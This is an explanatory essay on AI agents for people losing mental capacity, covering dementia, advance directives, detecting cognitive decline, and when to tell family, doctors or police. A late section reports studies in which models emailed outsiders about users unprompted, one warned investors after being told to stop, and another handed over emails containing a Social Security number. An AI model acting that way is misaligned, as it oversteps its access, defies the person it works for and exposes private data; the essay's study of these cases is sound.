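# AI agents for people losing mental capacity: advance directives and precedent autonomy

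## What changes when someone who relies on an AI agent starts to lose capacity?

Dementia is the loss of memory, language and judgment caused by certain brain diseases, most often Alzheimer's. The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that nearly 10 million more develop it every year. As it advances, people lose the ability to run their own affairs, and someone else has to decide which treatment they get, where they live and what happens to their money. Over the past fifty years or so, lawyers and doctors have developed ways to prepare for this, mainly by letting people write down instructions or appoint someone they trust.

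An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as paying bills or answering mail, as well as answering questions. These agents became widely available in 2026. An agent takes its instructions from the person whose account it runs on. If that person develops dementia, they will at some point lose the capacity to make some of the decisions behind those instructions, but the agent will still be running.

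### What the agents do, and what they need from the user

OpenAI released its agents, called dots, to Pro subscribers in September 2026 and to subscribers on the larger Plus plan on 2 December. OpenAI describes them in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* as assistants that "take on ongoing responsibilities". In the company's examples, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, or finds that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), and American users can let ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval.

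Google made its agent, Tasks in Gemini, free in six countries in November. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), a Google vice president had it call two car dealerships at once, wait on hold, book a service and add the appointment to the calendar. After a surprise $389 electricity bill, it also went through old statements and traced the cost to a heat pump switching on at peak prices. The agent draws on the user's email, calendar, passwords, files and payment cards.

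AI agents are also gaining access to medical and financial records. Since July, Americans have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). In May, Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT could link to accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, though at that time it could only read balances and transactions, not move money.

CBS News interviewed Megan Roszak, a San Francisco business founder, for *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*. Roszak uses an agent to return online purchases, a chore Roszak used to neglect because it was annoying, and recently had it book an appointment with the electric company. People in the early stages of dementia also neglect such chores, though for a different reason, and an agent suits them at least as well.

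But the companies designed these products for users who pay attention. On its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* (Spark was the earlier name for Tasks), Google says the agent asks for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data, buys things or submits forms. It may hand the browser back to the user for passwords and payment details. Google warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection: "Your active supervision is the most important way to protect against risk". It adds that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop a mistake.

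AI agents do make mistakes. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a Meta employee, gave an agent access to email and then watched it delete files from her computer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East that agents acting with little input from users could leak medical information or "even deplete bank accounts".

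Safeguards such as confirmation requests and task lists become less reliable when a user's short-term memory is failing. To answer a confirmation request, the user has to remember what they asked for, understand what the agent is about to do, and notice any mismatch. A confused person can press "approve" just as easily as before, so their approval is much weaker evidence that they understand and want the action. A list of running tasks helps only if the user remembers to look at it, and a scheduled task keeps running after the user has forgotten setting it up.

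Google's spending cap is the exception. It already works as a crude instruction from a person's earlier self to their later one. A limit they set while well still applies as their capacity declines, with no further effort, unless they raise it or a caller persuades them to.

### How people lose capacity

Capacity is the ability, as judged by law or medicine, to make a particular decision at a particular time. The legal test is roughly whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. A diagnosis alone does not settle whether someone has capacity, because decisions differ in difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes that someone may lose the ability to make complex medical decisions and still be able to make everyday ones. On the same afternoon, a woman may be able to choose her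 supper but unable to decide whether to sell her house.

Doctors usually describe dementia in three stages, though the boundaries are rough. In the mild stage, people forget recent conversations, lose words, and struggle with tasks with many steps, such as a tax return. Most still live independently and can make many of their own decisions, including decisions about what should happen later. The moderate stage is usually the longest. People become confused about dates and places and may not recognise acquaintances. They need help with dressing and washing, and some become suspicious of the people who help them. In the severe stage, they lose most of their speech, need care around the clock, and eventually have trouble walking and swallowing.

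People over 65 live an average of four to eight years after an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and some live for twenty, according to the Alzheimer's Association, an American charity.

The decline is also uneven. A person may be lucid in the morning and confused by evening. In dementia with Lewy bodies, one of the more common types, alertness can change sharply within a day. An infection can make someone much worse for two weeks, after which they recover much of what they lost. An agent that treats one bad day as proof of lost capacity, or one good day as proof of recovery, could be wrong within days.

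A major stroke is different because the person loses capacity suddenly, on a known date. If they are unconscious, they give no new instructions that could conflict with the old ones. Some patients recover much of their ability over the following months.

People can also lose capacity temporarily. Delirium is a sudden confusion, often brought on by infection or surgery, that mostly clears within days or weeks. In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality. In mania, a feature of bipolar disorder, they have abnormal energy and confidence for days or weeks and may spend heavily. Of these people, someone in a manic episode will probably give an agent the most instructions, and the clearest and most insistent, and will have to live with its purchases afterwards. Some people who know that such episodes will recur write a self-binding directive, an instruction to overrule their refusals during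 an episode.

Temporary loss of capacity is common. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked capacity when key medical decisions were needed. For psychiatric inpatients, the average was around 40 to 45 per cent. Where capacity is likely to return, it is often sensible to put off decisions that can wait. With dementia, the person will usually be less able to take part later.

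### Directives, surrogates and the customary order

An advance directive gives a person's instructions, made while they have capacity, for what should happen after they lose it. The best-known kind is the living will, which records the treatments a person would want or refuse. For example, someone might ask doctors not to prolong their life in a persistent vegetative state, or to continue treatment whatever happens.

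People can also use a directive to name a surrogate, a human who decides for someone without capacity. If they haven't named anyone, a court may appoint a surrogate, or the law may supply one by default, often a spouse or adult child. For financial decisions, people usually sign a power of attorney, a legal document that appoints someone to act for them. An ordinary power of attorney lapses when the signer loses capacity, which is when the family needs it, so legislators created versions that stay valid, called the durable power of attorney in the United States and the lasting power of attorney in England and Wales.

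How should a surrogate decide? The customary answer in medical ethics puts three standards in order:

1. If the person left a directive that covers the situation, follow it.
2. If not, use substituted judgment: decide as the person would have decided if they still had capacity, going by their past choices and values.
3. If too little is known about the person for that, or if they never had capacity, decide by best interests, meaning what is good for them.

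The order is based on doctors' duty to respect the choices of patients who can decide, even choices that seem bad for them. On this view, the duty continues after a patient loses capacity, so a surrogate should follow the person's own choice, or the nearest thing to it, and consider their welfare only when no such choice can be found. Philosophers call the authority of the earlier decision precedent autonomy. English law instead counts a person's past and present wishes as part of their best interests.

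Funer and Hempeler give two reasons to rank a directive above a good guess at what the person would have wanted. First, a directive is direct evidence of a preference the person actually formed, whereas a reconstruction is an inference and may be mistaken. Second, they borrow an argument from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, for whom directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". On that account, writing a directive is an act of deciding, like signing a contract, and carries a weight that no forecast of the person's decision can have, however accurate. This matters for AI because preference predictors produce forecasts. They are statistical or AI models that estimate which treatment a person without capacity would have chosen.

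The order suits dementia less well than the cases for which the law first developed advance directives and substituted judgment, in which the patient was permanently unconscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a patient cannot have interests that differ from those of the person they used to be. People with dementia are conscious, and their likes and dislikes sometimes differ from those they had before. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier wishes should still take priority.

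### Ruth's three instructions

Ruth, an invented example, is a 66-year-old widow and retired teacher. An AI agent sorts and answers her mail, runs her bank account and keeps track of her medical records, which is slightly more than products on sale in December 2026 can do. She has no diagnosis, but she has been thinking about the possibility, so she tells the agent to keep any future diagnosis from her children, to keep her vegetarian, and never to move her to a care home.

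None of these is a choice between medical treatments, the usual subject of living wills. Ruth has not signed anything in front of a witness either. She has told her AI agent what she wants, as she does every day, and expects it to comply.

As long as Ruth has capacity, the agent can simply follow her latest instruction. If she decides in March to tell her daughter after all, that replaces what she said in January, and nobody needs to ask why, because a competent adult is entitled to change her mind.

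Suppose that six years later Ruth is in the moderate stage of dementia. She has eaten chicken at a neighbour's house, enjoyed it, and now asks the agent to add some to the weekly shop. The agent could follow what Ruth said before, what she says now, or what she would say if she had her capacity back and could look at her present situation. The first two conflict, and we can only guess at the third. She might be appalled, or she might laugh and say that an old woman should have what she likes. The agent has to choose, because Thursday's order will either include chicken or leave it out.

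Each source can lead the agent to a wrong decision. If the agent always obeys Ruth's latest instruction, it will cancel her home carer when she becomes convinced one evening that the carer has been stealing. If it always follows her earlier instruction, it will treat a real change of mind as a symptom, perhaps in the mild stage, when the decision is still hers to make. If it estimates what she would say with her capacity restored, it can draw on years of her mail and spending, but Ruth, the only person who could correct the estimate, no longer can.

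Human surrogates face the same three-way choice, but usually only after an event, such as a doctor's assessment or a court order, marks the start of their role. Ruth's agent has no such starting point, because it already has her passwords and has acted on her instructions for years. She will lose the ability to make some decisions long before others, so there is no single date on which it should stop following her instructions altogether.

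The agent will also have to answer questions that Ruth never thought to cover. Her husband is dead, and on a bad evening she may ask it when he will be home. Some carers would reply that he is at work. Ethicists call this therapeutic deception, which means telling a person with dementia something untrue, or leaving a false belief uncorrected, to spare them distress. Ruth left no instruction about whether the agent may deceive her in this way.

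Ruth's wish about the care home may not matter for a decade, if ever. Her instruction to keep a diagnosis from her children will probably matter first, perhaps when the agent finds a letter from a memory clinic in her mail, and while she can still change her mind.

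## Can an AI agent tell that its user's mind is declining?

An agent that handles someone's mail, money and calendar could detect signs of decline before a doctor does, because people's speech and bill-paying change, on average, years before a dementia diagnosis. But the changes are small and have many other causes, so current methods cannot reliably identify which users are affected.

### What the agent could measure

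An agent can compare a user with other people of the same age, or with the same user's own past.

| Sign | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | Variety of vocabulary, and how often words like "thing" replace a name | The user's older emails, or people of similar age and education |
| Repeated questions | How often the user asks something the agent answered recently | The same user a year ago |
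| Speech pauses | Number and length of silences | Healthy speakers doing the same task, or the user's old recordings |
| Typing rhythm | Time between keystrokes, number of corrections | The same user on the same keyboard |
| Missed payments | Bills paid late, twice or not at all | The user's payment record before the agent took over |
| Lost appointments | Missed or double-booked appointments | The user's earlier calendar |
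| Changed voice commands | Wording, length, failed and repeated attempts | The user's earlier commands of the same kind |

Researchers have studied speech more than other signs of decline. People with Alzheimer's disease begin to pause and hesitate more, repeat themselves, struggle to find words and misuse pronouns. Most speech studies compare people who are already ill with healthy people, often while both groups describe the same picture. An agent would usually have only ordinary conversation to work with.

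### Speech

Speech models are good at separating people with Alzheimer's from healthy people. They are much worse at detecting mild cognitive impairment, in which memory or thinking has measurably declined but the person still manages everyday life.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, trained a model on raw recordings. On a standard English dataset, where every speaker either had Alzheimer's or was healthy, it was right 89 per cent of the time. The team also recorded 166 people at two Beijing hospitals, many of them with mild impairment. The model had to classify these people as normal, mildly impaired or having dementia, and was right only 51 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the speaking task. It did best when people talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, which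 is the task most like talking to an agent.

*ADCeleb*, by Gao, Favaro and colleagues, collected YouTube recordings, such as television interviews, of 40 public figures who later disclosed that they had Alzheimer's and 40 healthy people matched by age, sex and ethnicity. Models that combined voice and wording told the two groups apart with 72 per cent accuracy from speech recorded six to ten years before diagnosis, and 80 per cent from one to five years before. In the earlier period, wording alone did as well as the two combined. That is encouraging for an agent that mainly reads text, but with only 80 speakers, classifying a few of them differently would noticeably change the accuracy.

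Other researchers have tried to predict which people with mild impairment will develop dementia. Hinojosa-Calleja, Calm and colleagues (2026), in *Survival analysis of spontaneous speech for predicting mild cognitive impairment-to-dementia conversion*, followed 853 people at a Barcelona memory clinic, of whom 187 developed dementia. Each person did three one-minute speaking tasks at the start. The researchers compared people in pairs and scored the model by how often it gave the higher risk to the one who developed dementia sooner. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

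A test of naming as many animals as possible in a minute scored 0.74, close to the 0.77 for a full set of cognitive tests. People with the highest predicted risk named about nine different animals, and those with the lowest named about nineteen. Describing a picture scored 0.58, worse than a model that used only the person's age, sex, education and one genetic risk factor. An agent could offer its user a short, demanding test like the animal one, and would learn more from it than from listening to their conversations.

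In *Prediction of Alzheimer's disease progression within 6 years using speech*, Amini, Hao and colleagues used transcripts of cognitive tests lasting about an hour to predict which people with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Of 166 people, 90 did so within six years. The model correctly identified 81 per cent of those who did and 75 per cent of those who did not. The researchers left out people with normal cognition, who make up most users of an AI agent, because they thought the tests had limited value for predicting decline in people who show no signs of it.

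### Chatbot interviews

Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, studied a situation closer to an agent's. They recruited 170 Americans aged 55 or over online and had a chatbot interview them in writing about their work, family, friendships and hobbies. Excluding people who failed attention checks or had incomplete data left 153. The researchers then tested whether AI models could tell from the answers who had earlier said yes to the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?"

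The best model using the interview was right for 23 of the 31 people in the test group, or 74 per cent. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from 57 to 86 per cent. Guessing "no" for everyone would have been right for 20. A model that used questionnaires, personality scores and a timed task instead of the interview was right for 27, but some of those questionnaires measure nearly the same thing the model was predicting.

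The participants reported what they believed about themselves, which is different from a diagnosis. Some people worry about their memory without being impaired, and some impaired people notice nothing. The interviews also barely predicted scores on the timed task, the study's one objective measure of thinking. The best model explained less than 6 per cent of the differences between people. Newer AI models might do better, but showing that would require a larger study with clinical diagnoses.

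Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, built a voice agent for people whom doctors already suspected of having dementia. It interviewed 30 of them, each with a spouse, adult child or other companion, on about thirty topics. The researchers compared the symptoms it found with those that specialists found in separate interviews, and describe the agreement as promising. They did not test whether the agent could diagnose anyone. The companions could also mention repeated questions that the patients had forgotten asking, which is help that Ruth's agent doesn't have.

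### Missed payments

The largest body of evidence on real behaviour comes from credit records. Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, matched the credit files of 2.4 million older Americans with their public health insurance records. Over the 18 years of data, 477,324 of them were diagnosed with dementia. The researchers compared each diagnosed person with their own earlier record and with people who were never diagnosed.

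Late payments were slightly more common as early as seven years before a dementia diagnosis. In the last year before it, the chance of having a late payment in a given quarter was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points above a baseline of 7.6 per cent, and credit scores fell by 5 to 7 points on average. There was no such pattern in the years before a diagnosis of cancer or a broken hip. A smaller study by Nicholas and Langa (2020) had already found that the pattern in dementia differs from that in other illnesses.

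Late payments do become more common before diagnosis, but they are weak evidence that any one person is impaired. Even in the last year before diagnosis, about 90 per cent of people had no late payment in a given quarter. If 5 per cent of an agent's users had undetected impairment and the others paid late at the baseline rate, a late payment would raise the chance that a particular user is impaired from 5 per cent to about 6.

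An agent sees more than a credit bureau does. It might notice that someone who has kept careful accounts for thirty years has paid the plumber twice and left three reminders unopened. That is probably much stronger evidence of decline than one late payment, but the credit study doesn't show how much stronger.

### Simulated users

*Cogniscope* (Drishti and Farooque, 2025) reports 85 per cent accuracy at detecting cognitive decline from social media behaviour, but its 200 users were simulated. The researchers assigned healthy users a video-watching time of 85 to 100 seconds, users with mild impairment 60 to 80, and users with early Alzheimer's 35 to 55. A language model or a template then wrote each user's video summaries to match the assigned condition. The detector was therefore recovering differences that the researchers had built into the data. When they added more random variation, accuracy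 fell to 72 per cent.

A simulation like this can help researchers debug a method before they try it on people, but it is not evidence that real people's behaviour changes in these ways. The simulated users also never get better, whereas real people confused by an infection often do. Drishti and Farooque also list typing patterns among the known predictors of decline, but the work they cite for this is a trial of whether online conversation improves cognition.

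### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a company runs a detector on 10,000 older users, 500 of whom have impairment that nobody has noticed. The detector flags 80 per cent of the impaired users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 80 per cent of the rest (its specificity), which is roughly what the better speech studies achieved.

It flags 400 of the 500 impaired users and misses 100. It also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 unimpaired users, or 20 per cent. Only 400 of the 2,300 flags, about 17 per cent, are correct.

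The same detector would look much better in a typical study, where around half the participants are impaired. With 500 impaired and 500 unimpaired people, it would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 100, so 80 per cent of its flags would be right. Its error rates are the same among the 10,000 users, but a much larger share of them are healthy, so more of its flags are false. Raising specificity to 95 per cent would cut the false flags among those users to 475, and nearly half of all flags would then be right.

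The detector is more useful for reassurance. Of the 7,700 users it doesn't flag, 100 (1.3 per cent) are impaired, compared with 5 per cent of all users.

### Measuring the same person repeatedly

An agent has one big advantage over a clinic: it sees the same person every day. *National Institute on Aging PREPARE Challenge* (2025), from the team behind the speech-based detector SpeechCARE, points out that a single recording misses gradual decline. The team is developing an app to collect recordings over time.

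How much this helps depends on why the detector makes mistakes. Suppose the company flags a user only after three positive checks in a row. If the mistakes come from chance events, such as a bad night's sleep, few healthy people will test positive all three times. If the mistakes have lasting causes, the same healthy people will test positive every time. In the middle case below, half of the wrong results come from people the detector always gets wrong, and half come from chance.

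| Rule | Impaired users flagged | Unimpaired users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Three in a row, all errors chance | 256 | 76 | 77% |
| Three in a row, half the errors recurring | 316 | about 960 | 25% |
| Three in a row, all errors recurring | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |

Comparing people with their own past avoids some recurring errors. A man who has always spoken slowly and used few words will look impaired when compared with the average person, but not when compared with himself ten years ago. Gao and colleagues describe earlier research that found President Reagan's vocabulary narrowed over time while he used more fillers and vague words. That research found no such change in President Bush.

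This comparison doesn't help when something other than dementia has caused a lasting change. If a woman becomes depressed in March, or her hearing gets worse, every later check will differ from her baseline. The baseline can be wrong too. An agent that started work after the decline began will treat an impaired year as normal, and one that compares each month only with the month before may never notice a slow decline. Ruth's emails from ten years ago would be a better baseline than her first months with the agent.

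Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely if the agent reacts to any single positive result. If monthly checks had 80 per cent specificity and their errors were independent, 93 per cent of healthy users would get at least one positive result within a year.

### Other causes of the same signs

Depression is probably the most important condition that an agent could mistake for cognitive decline. It can slow speech, weaken concentration and leave letters unopened. Gresenz and colleagues found that people's finances also changed before a diagnosis of depression and, more weakly, before a diagnosis of glaucoma, perhaps because people with failing sight have trouble with bills. In the Barcelona study, 37 per cent of the people whose impairment stayed stable had depression, against 28 per cent of those who went on to develop dementia. According to *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease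 Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026), other neurological and psychiatric conditions can also produce speech similar to that of people with Alzheimer's.

Medicines can have the same effect. Some sleeping pills, strong painkillers, and drugs for allergies or bladder problems make older people confused. An agent with access to Ruth's medical records could at least check whether the change began when she started a new prescription.

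People speaking a second language may pause more and use a smaller vocabulary, which a detector built on native speakers can mistake for impairment. Speech recognition adds further errors. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading a fixed list of commands to Amazon's Alexa. The recognition software made more errors with speakers who had dementia than with healthy speakers, though no more with those who had mild impairment, and a larger version of the software narrowed the gap. The paper also cites evidence that recognition is less accurate for speakers with some accents, second-language speakers and speakers of African American English.

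Speech recognition errors may lead an agent to record a clear request as a muddled one and count it as a sign of confusion. Cohn and colleagues mention a study in which dementia detectors worked better on transcripts with the recognition errors left in, presumably because the software makes more errors on impaired speech. A detector that relies on these errors will probably also flag healthy people whose accents the software transcribes poorly.

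### How the agent hides decline

A capable agent removes many of the signs of decline that it or anyone else might look for. If it pays Ruth's bills, none are late. If it reminds her of her appointments, she keeps them, and if it polishes her letters, her daughter sees no change in how she writes.

Something similar seems to happen when relatives step in. In the credit records, late payments peaked in the six months after diagnosis and eventually declined, even though dementia gets worse. Gresenz and colleagues think this is partly because a diagnosis prompts families to help with money. They also note that automatic payments protect people who forget to pay, but someone with early dementia may be unable to restart them if they stop, for example after the bank replaces a card.

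An agent could also delay a diagnosis. Doctors distinguish mild impairment from dementia largely by whether the person can still manage everyday life independently. If an agent does Ruth's tax return and her doctor asks whether her finances are in order, she may truthfully say yes even if she could no longer manage them herself.

None of this is a reason to withhold help. Researchers are trying to keep people with early dementia functioning for longer. In the pilot trial *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, an Alexa device delivered a programme built around two or three goals that each participant had chosen. But the agent could also record how often it supplies a missing date, corrects a sum or answers the same question again. Ruth's family may miss these mistakes because they see her letters only after the agent has corrected them. If she needed five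 corrections a month last year and needs thirty now, a doctor would want to know.

### What a flag can justify

When only about one flag in six is right, a flag justifies easy steps that do little harm if the flag is wrong. The agent can tell Ruth specifically what it has noticed, such as that she has asked about the same appointment five times this week, but it should not tell her that she has dementia. It can suggest that she see her doctor, who can look for treatable causes, and can offer her a short test first. It can also suggest that she choose a surrogate, which is sensible at 66 whether or not the flag is right.

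Even a suggestion to see a doctor has drawbacks. In the example, 1,900 healthy people would get a worrying message. Breithaupt and colleagues report that the average wait for an American memory clinic is already more than a year. Sending all 2,300 flagged users to specialists would make the 400 who need one wait longer, so it is better for flagged users to see a family doctor first.

A flag cannot justify ignoring Ruth's instructions, freezing her account or giving someone else control of it. Most flagged users are unimpaired, and many of those who are impaired can still make most of their own decisions. The legal test of capacity, which no detector replaces, determines whether Ruth can make a particular decision. Whether the agent may tell anyone besides Ruth is a separate question.

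Because Ruth still has capacity, she can also decide whether the agent should look for these signs. Some people would want the earliest possible warning, and others would rather not know.

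## Should the agent tell family, doctors or banks?

While a user still has capacity, an agent that suspects decline should normally tell the user and let them decide whether to tell anyone else. The main exceptions are emergencies and cases where the user has already agreed that the agent may contact a particular person. Doctors follow roughly the same rule, but they also have legal duties that AI companies don't.

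### What telling someone can achieve

The best reason to speak up early is that some preparations are possible only while the person has capacity. Ruth can sign a power of attorney only while she understands what it does. If she waits too long, her children may have to ask a court for authority over her money, which takes longer and costs more.

The medical reasons are weaker. A doctor can look for treatable causes, such as a thyroid problem or a lack of vitamin B12. Some drugs slow Alzheimer's a little if patients start them early. In the main trial of lecanemab, one such drug, patients declined 27 per cent more slowly over 18 months, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale. Some had swelling or small bleeds in the brain.

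Families often avoid talking about driving. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) asked older Americans for their views on storyboards about home agents. One woman described her 92-year-old mother-in-law, who had knocked off about four side mirrors and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car. The woman thought her mother-in-law might listen to an agent too, because it would be "like a stranger".

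A relative or bank that knows someone is getting confused can also question a strange payment before the money has gone.

Most of these benefits don't require the agent to go behind Ruth's back. If it warns her, she can get the check-up and sign the papers herself. Telling her daughter helps mainly if Ruth forgets the warning, doesn't believe it or can no longer act on it.

### What it can cost

Most warnings would be wrong, since only about one flag in six was correct in the earlier example. Ruth can ignore a mistaken warning sent to her, but if her daughter receives one, she may start to treat every lost key as proof of decline.

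A correct warning can also do harm. British drivers must report a dementia diagnosis to the licensing agency. Many keep their licence for a while, with regular reviews, but some lose it, which is serious for someone who lives miles from a shop. American health insurers can't turn people away because of an existing illness, but companies that sell long-term care insurance can. Relatives may also take over Ruth's bank card long before she needs them to.

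Some relatives would exploit news of a person's decline. A son who is already stealing from his mother's account could take more if he learned that she no longer remembers what she spends. An agent can't easily tell him apart from a worried son.

Users may also start hiding their symptoms. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that fear of forced treatment leads some people to conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. People afraid of losing their independence have a similar motive to stop asking their agent what day it is, or to stop using it.

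If the agent tells Ruth's daughter, Ruth will probably find out too, even if she had chosen not to know.

Older people disagree about whether an agent should alert others. Chang and colleagues interviewed 16 people who considered themselves healthy, and nine people with memory problems together with their family carers. Many of those with memory problems wanted the agent to alert both them and their carers. A 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes like the overspending in one of the study's stories, "my children need to know". Several healthy participants wanted no agent at all, and one said it should stay out of people's finances. But a healthy man who insisted that he never forgot a bill thought the agent in the story was right to report the overspending. The carers' presence may have made the people with memory problems more likely to agree to alerts.

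*Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) describes earlier research in which older adults wanted to keep control for as long as possible and have the assistant share more if their health declined.

### The rules for doctors

| | Telling relatives about memory problems | Unsafe driving | Danger to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK doctor | Needs consent while the patient has capacity, with rare exceptions | Should tell the licensing agency if the patient won't stop driving | May tell the police or the person at risk |
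| Californian doctor | May not if a patient with capacity objects | Must report dementia severe enough to impair driving | A psychotherapist must try to protect an identifiable victim |
| AI company | Has no professional duty of confidentiality | Has no duty to report | May tell the police in an emergency under US law, but need not |

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, lets doctors disclose information without consent to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The UK's General Medical Council allows disclosure when silence would put other people at risk of death or serious harm. If a patient is unsafe to drive, it expects doctors to first try persuading them to stop, and to warn them, if possible, before contacting the licensing agency. Most American states let doctors decide whether to report a driver.

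The duty to warn of danger comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the victim.

A 2020 English case, *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, is closer to Ruth's situation. A man with Huntington's disease, which each of his children had a one in two chance of inheriting, refused to let his doctors tell his pregnant daughter. She later sued, and the High Court held that the doctors had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but that they had not breached that duty by keeping his secret. Ruth's children would have a weaker claim, because most dementia isn't inherited in this way.

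### Why AI companies usually fall outside them

HIPAA covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, so it generally doesn't protect copies of her records that Ruth puts into a consumer app. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that AI assistants also owe their users no fiduciary duty, the legal duty that obliges a lawyer or trustee to act in a client's interest. Such a duty would bar them from sharing information in ways that harm the user.

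Data protection law does bind the companies. The EU's GDPR gives extra protection to health information, and the UK has kept a very similar version. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this protection also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. So an agent's guess that Ruth has dementia, based on her bills and emails, probably counts as health information even if it's wrong.

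The company can share that guess only with Ruth's explicit consent or under one of a few exceptions. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person can't consent, and Ruth can. British law has another exception for safeguarding adults who can't protect themselves, but it applies only if they can't consent, the company can't reasonably get their consent, or asking would undermine the protection.

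In the US, privacy protection depends partly on the state. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information inferred by an algorithm and requires consent for any sharing the service doesn't need. A federal law on stored emails and messages may also apply, although Cheon and colleagues leave open whether it covers chatbots. Its emergency exception allows disclosure to government authorities, so a company relying on it could tell the police about Ruth but could not tell her daughter.

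### What the companies offer

The nearest existing product is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2026. It covers suicide and self-harm, not cognitive decline. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact then gets a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in with the user. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that the company doesn't share chat details or transcripts.

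The design is a good starting point for dementia, because the user chooses the contact while well and hears about the alert before the contact does. But a reviewer can judge a suicidal message far more easily than a slow change over two years. Many people don't know the feature exists. When a producer for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature also wasn't available in voice mode, which may be the easiest way for someone with dementia to use an agent.

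Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to see when each company might report a user to the police. Only OpenAI limited such reports to an imminent risk of harm to other people, though its general privacy policy is broader. Anthropic's terms also cover serious harm to property, and Google's cover harm to "rights, property, or safety". None of the six discloses whether it would tell the user afterwards. The provisions the study quotes don't mention cognitive decline, but the researchers weren't looking for products that alert families.

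These policies could affect people with dementia, because it can make them suspicious and angry. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic contacted the authorities. She had written to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Someone with dementia who types a threat against their neighbours may need a doctor more than the police.

### Models that reported users unprompted

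Some models have contacted outsiders when nobody asked them to. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) had ten models summarise a user's documents in 303 invented workplace cases. The models had access to email and no instruction to report anything. Six sent reports in at least some cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in more than 90 per cent, including cases about private matters such as job hunting and political views, though some of those reports accused the employer of spying.

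*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run it sent facts from his files to a lawyer, and after he told it to stop, it warned investors. OpenAI's rules call for its models to refuse to help in such cases rather than act as enforcers, and Anthropic's call for raising concerns or declining to continue. The researchers were searching for failures, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

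Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and neither study was about illness. But a model that reports a job search might also report a memory problem, regardless of its maker's policy.

An agent can also reveal too much when a relative asks for information. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent gave its owner's emails to another person who asked for them, without removing a Social Security number and a bank account number.

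### A procedure

An agent could follow four steps:

1. Tell the user, privately and specifically, and suggest something they can do about it.
2. If that doesn't work, contact the people the user has named, under the conditions the user agreed in advance.
3. Give each person only what they need in order to help.
4. Without consent, contact someone only to prevent serious and imminent harm, and choose whoever is best placed to prevent it. A human should review the decision if there is time.

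One storyboard that Chang and colleagues used shows why the agent should tell the user about a problem before it tells anyone else. In it, a woman assures her son that stopping at a green light was a one-off, and the agent interrupts to list two more driving mistakes. The agent could have told her about those mistakes before her son got into the car.

For the second step, the user should set conditions that both the user and the agent can check. "If I miss two bills in a month and don't fix it after a reminder, ask Margaret to ring me" is better than "tell Margaret if I seem to be getting dementia", which requires the agent to make a diagnosis. The user should also be able to list people the agent must never contact. Under the GDPR, consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give, so Ruth can't make her consent irrevocable while she has capacity.

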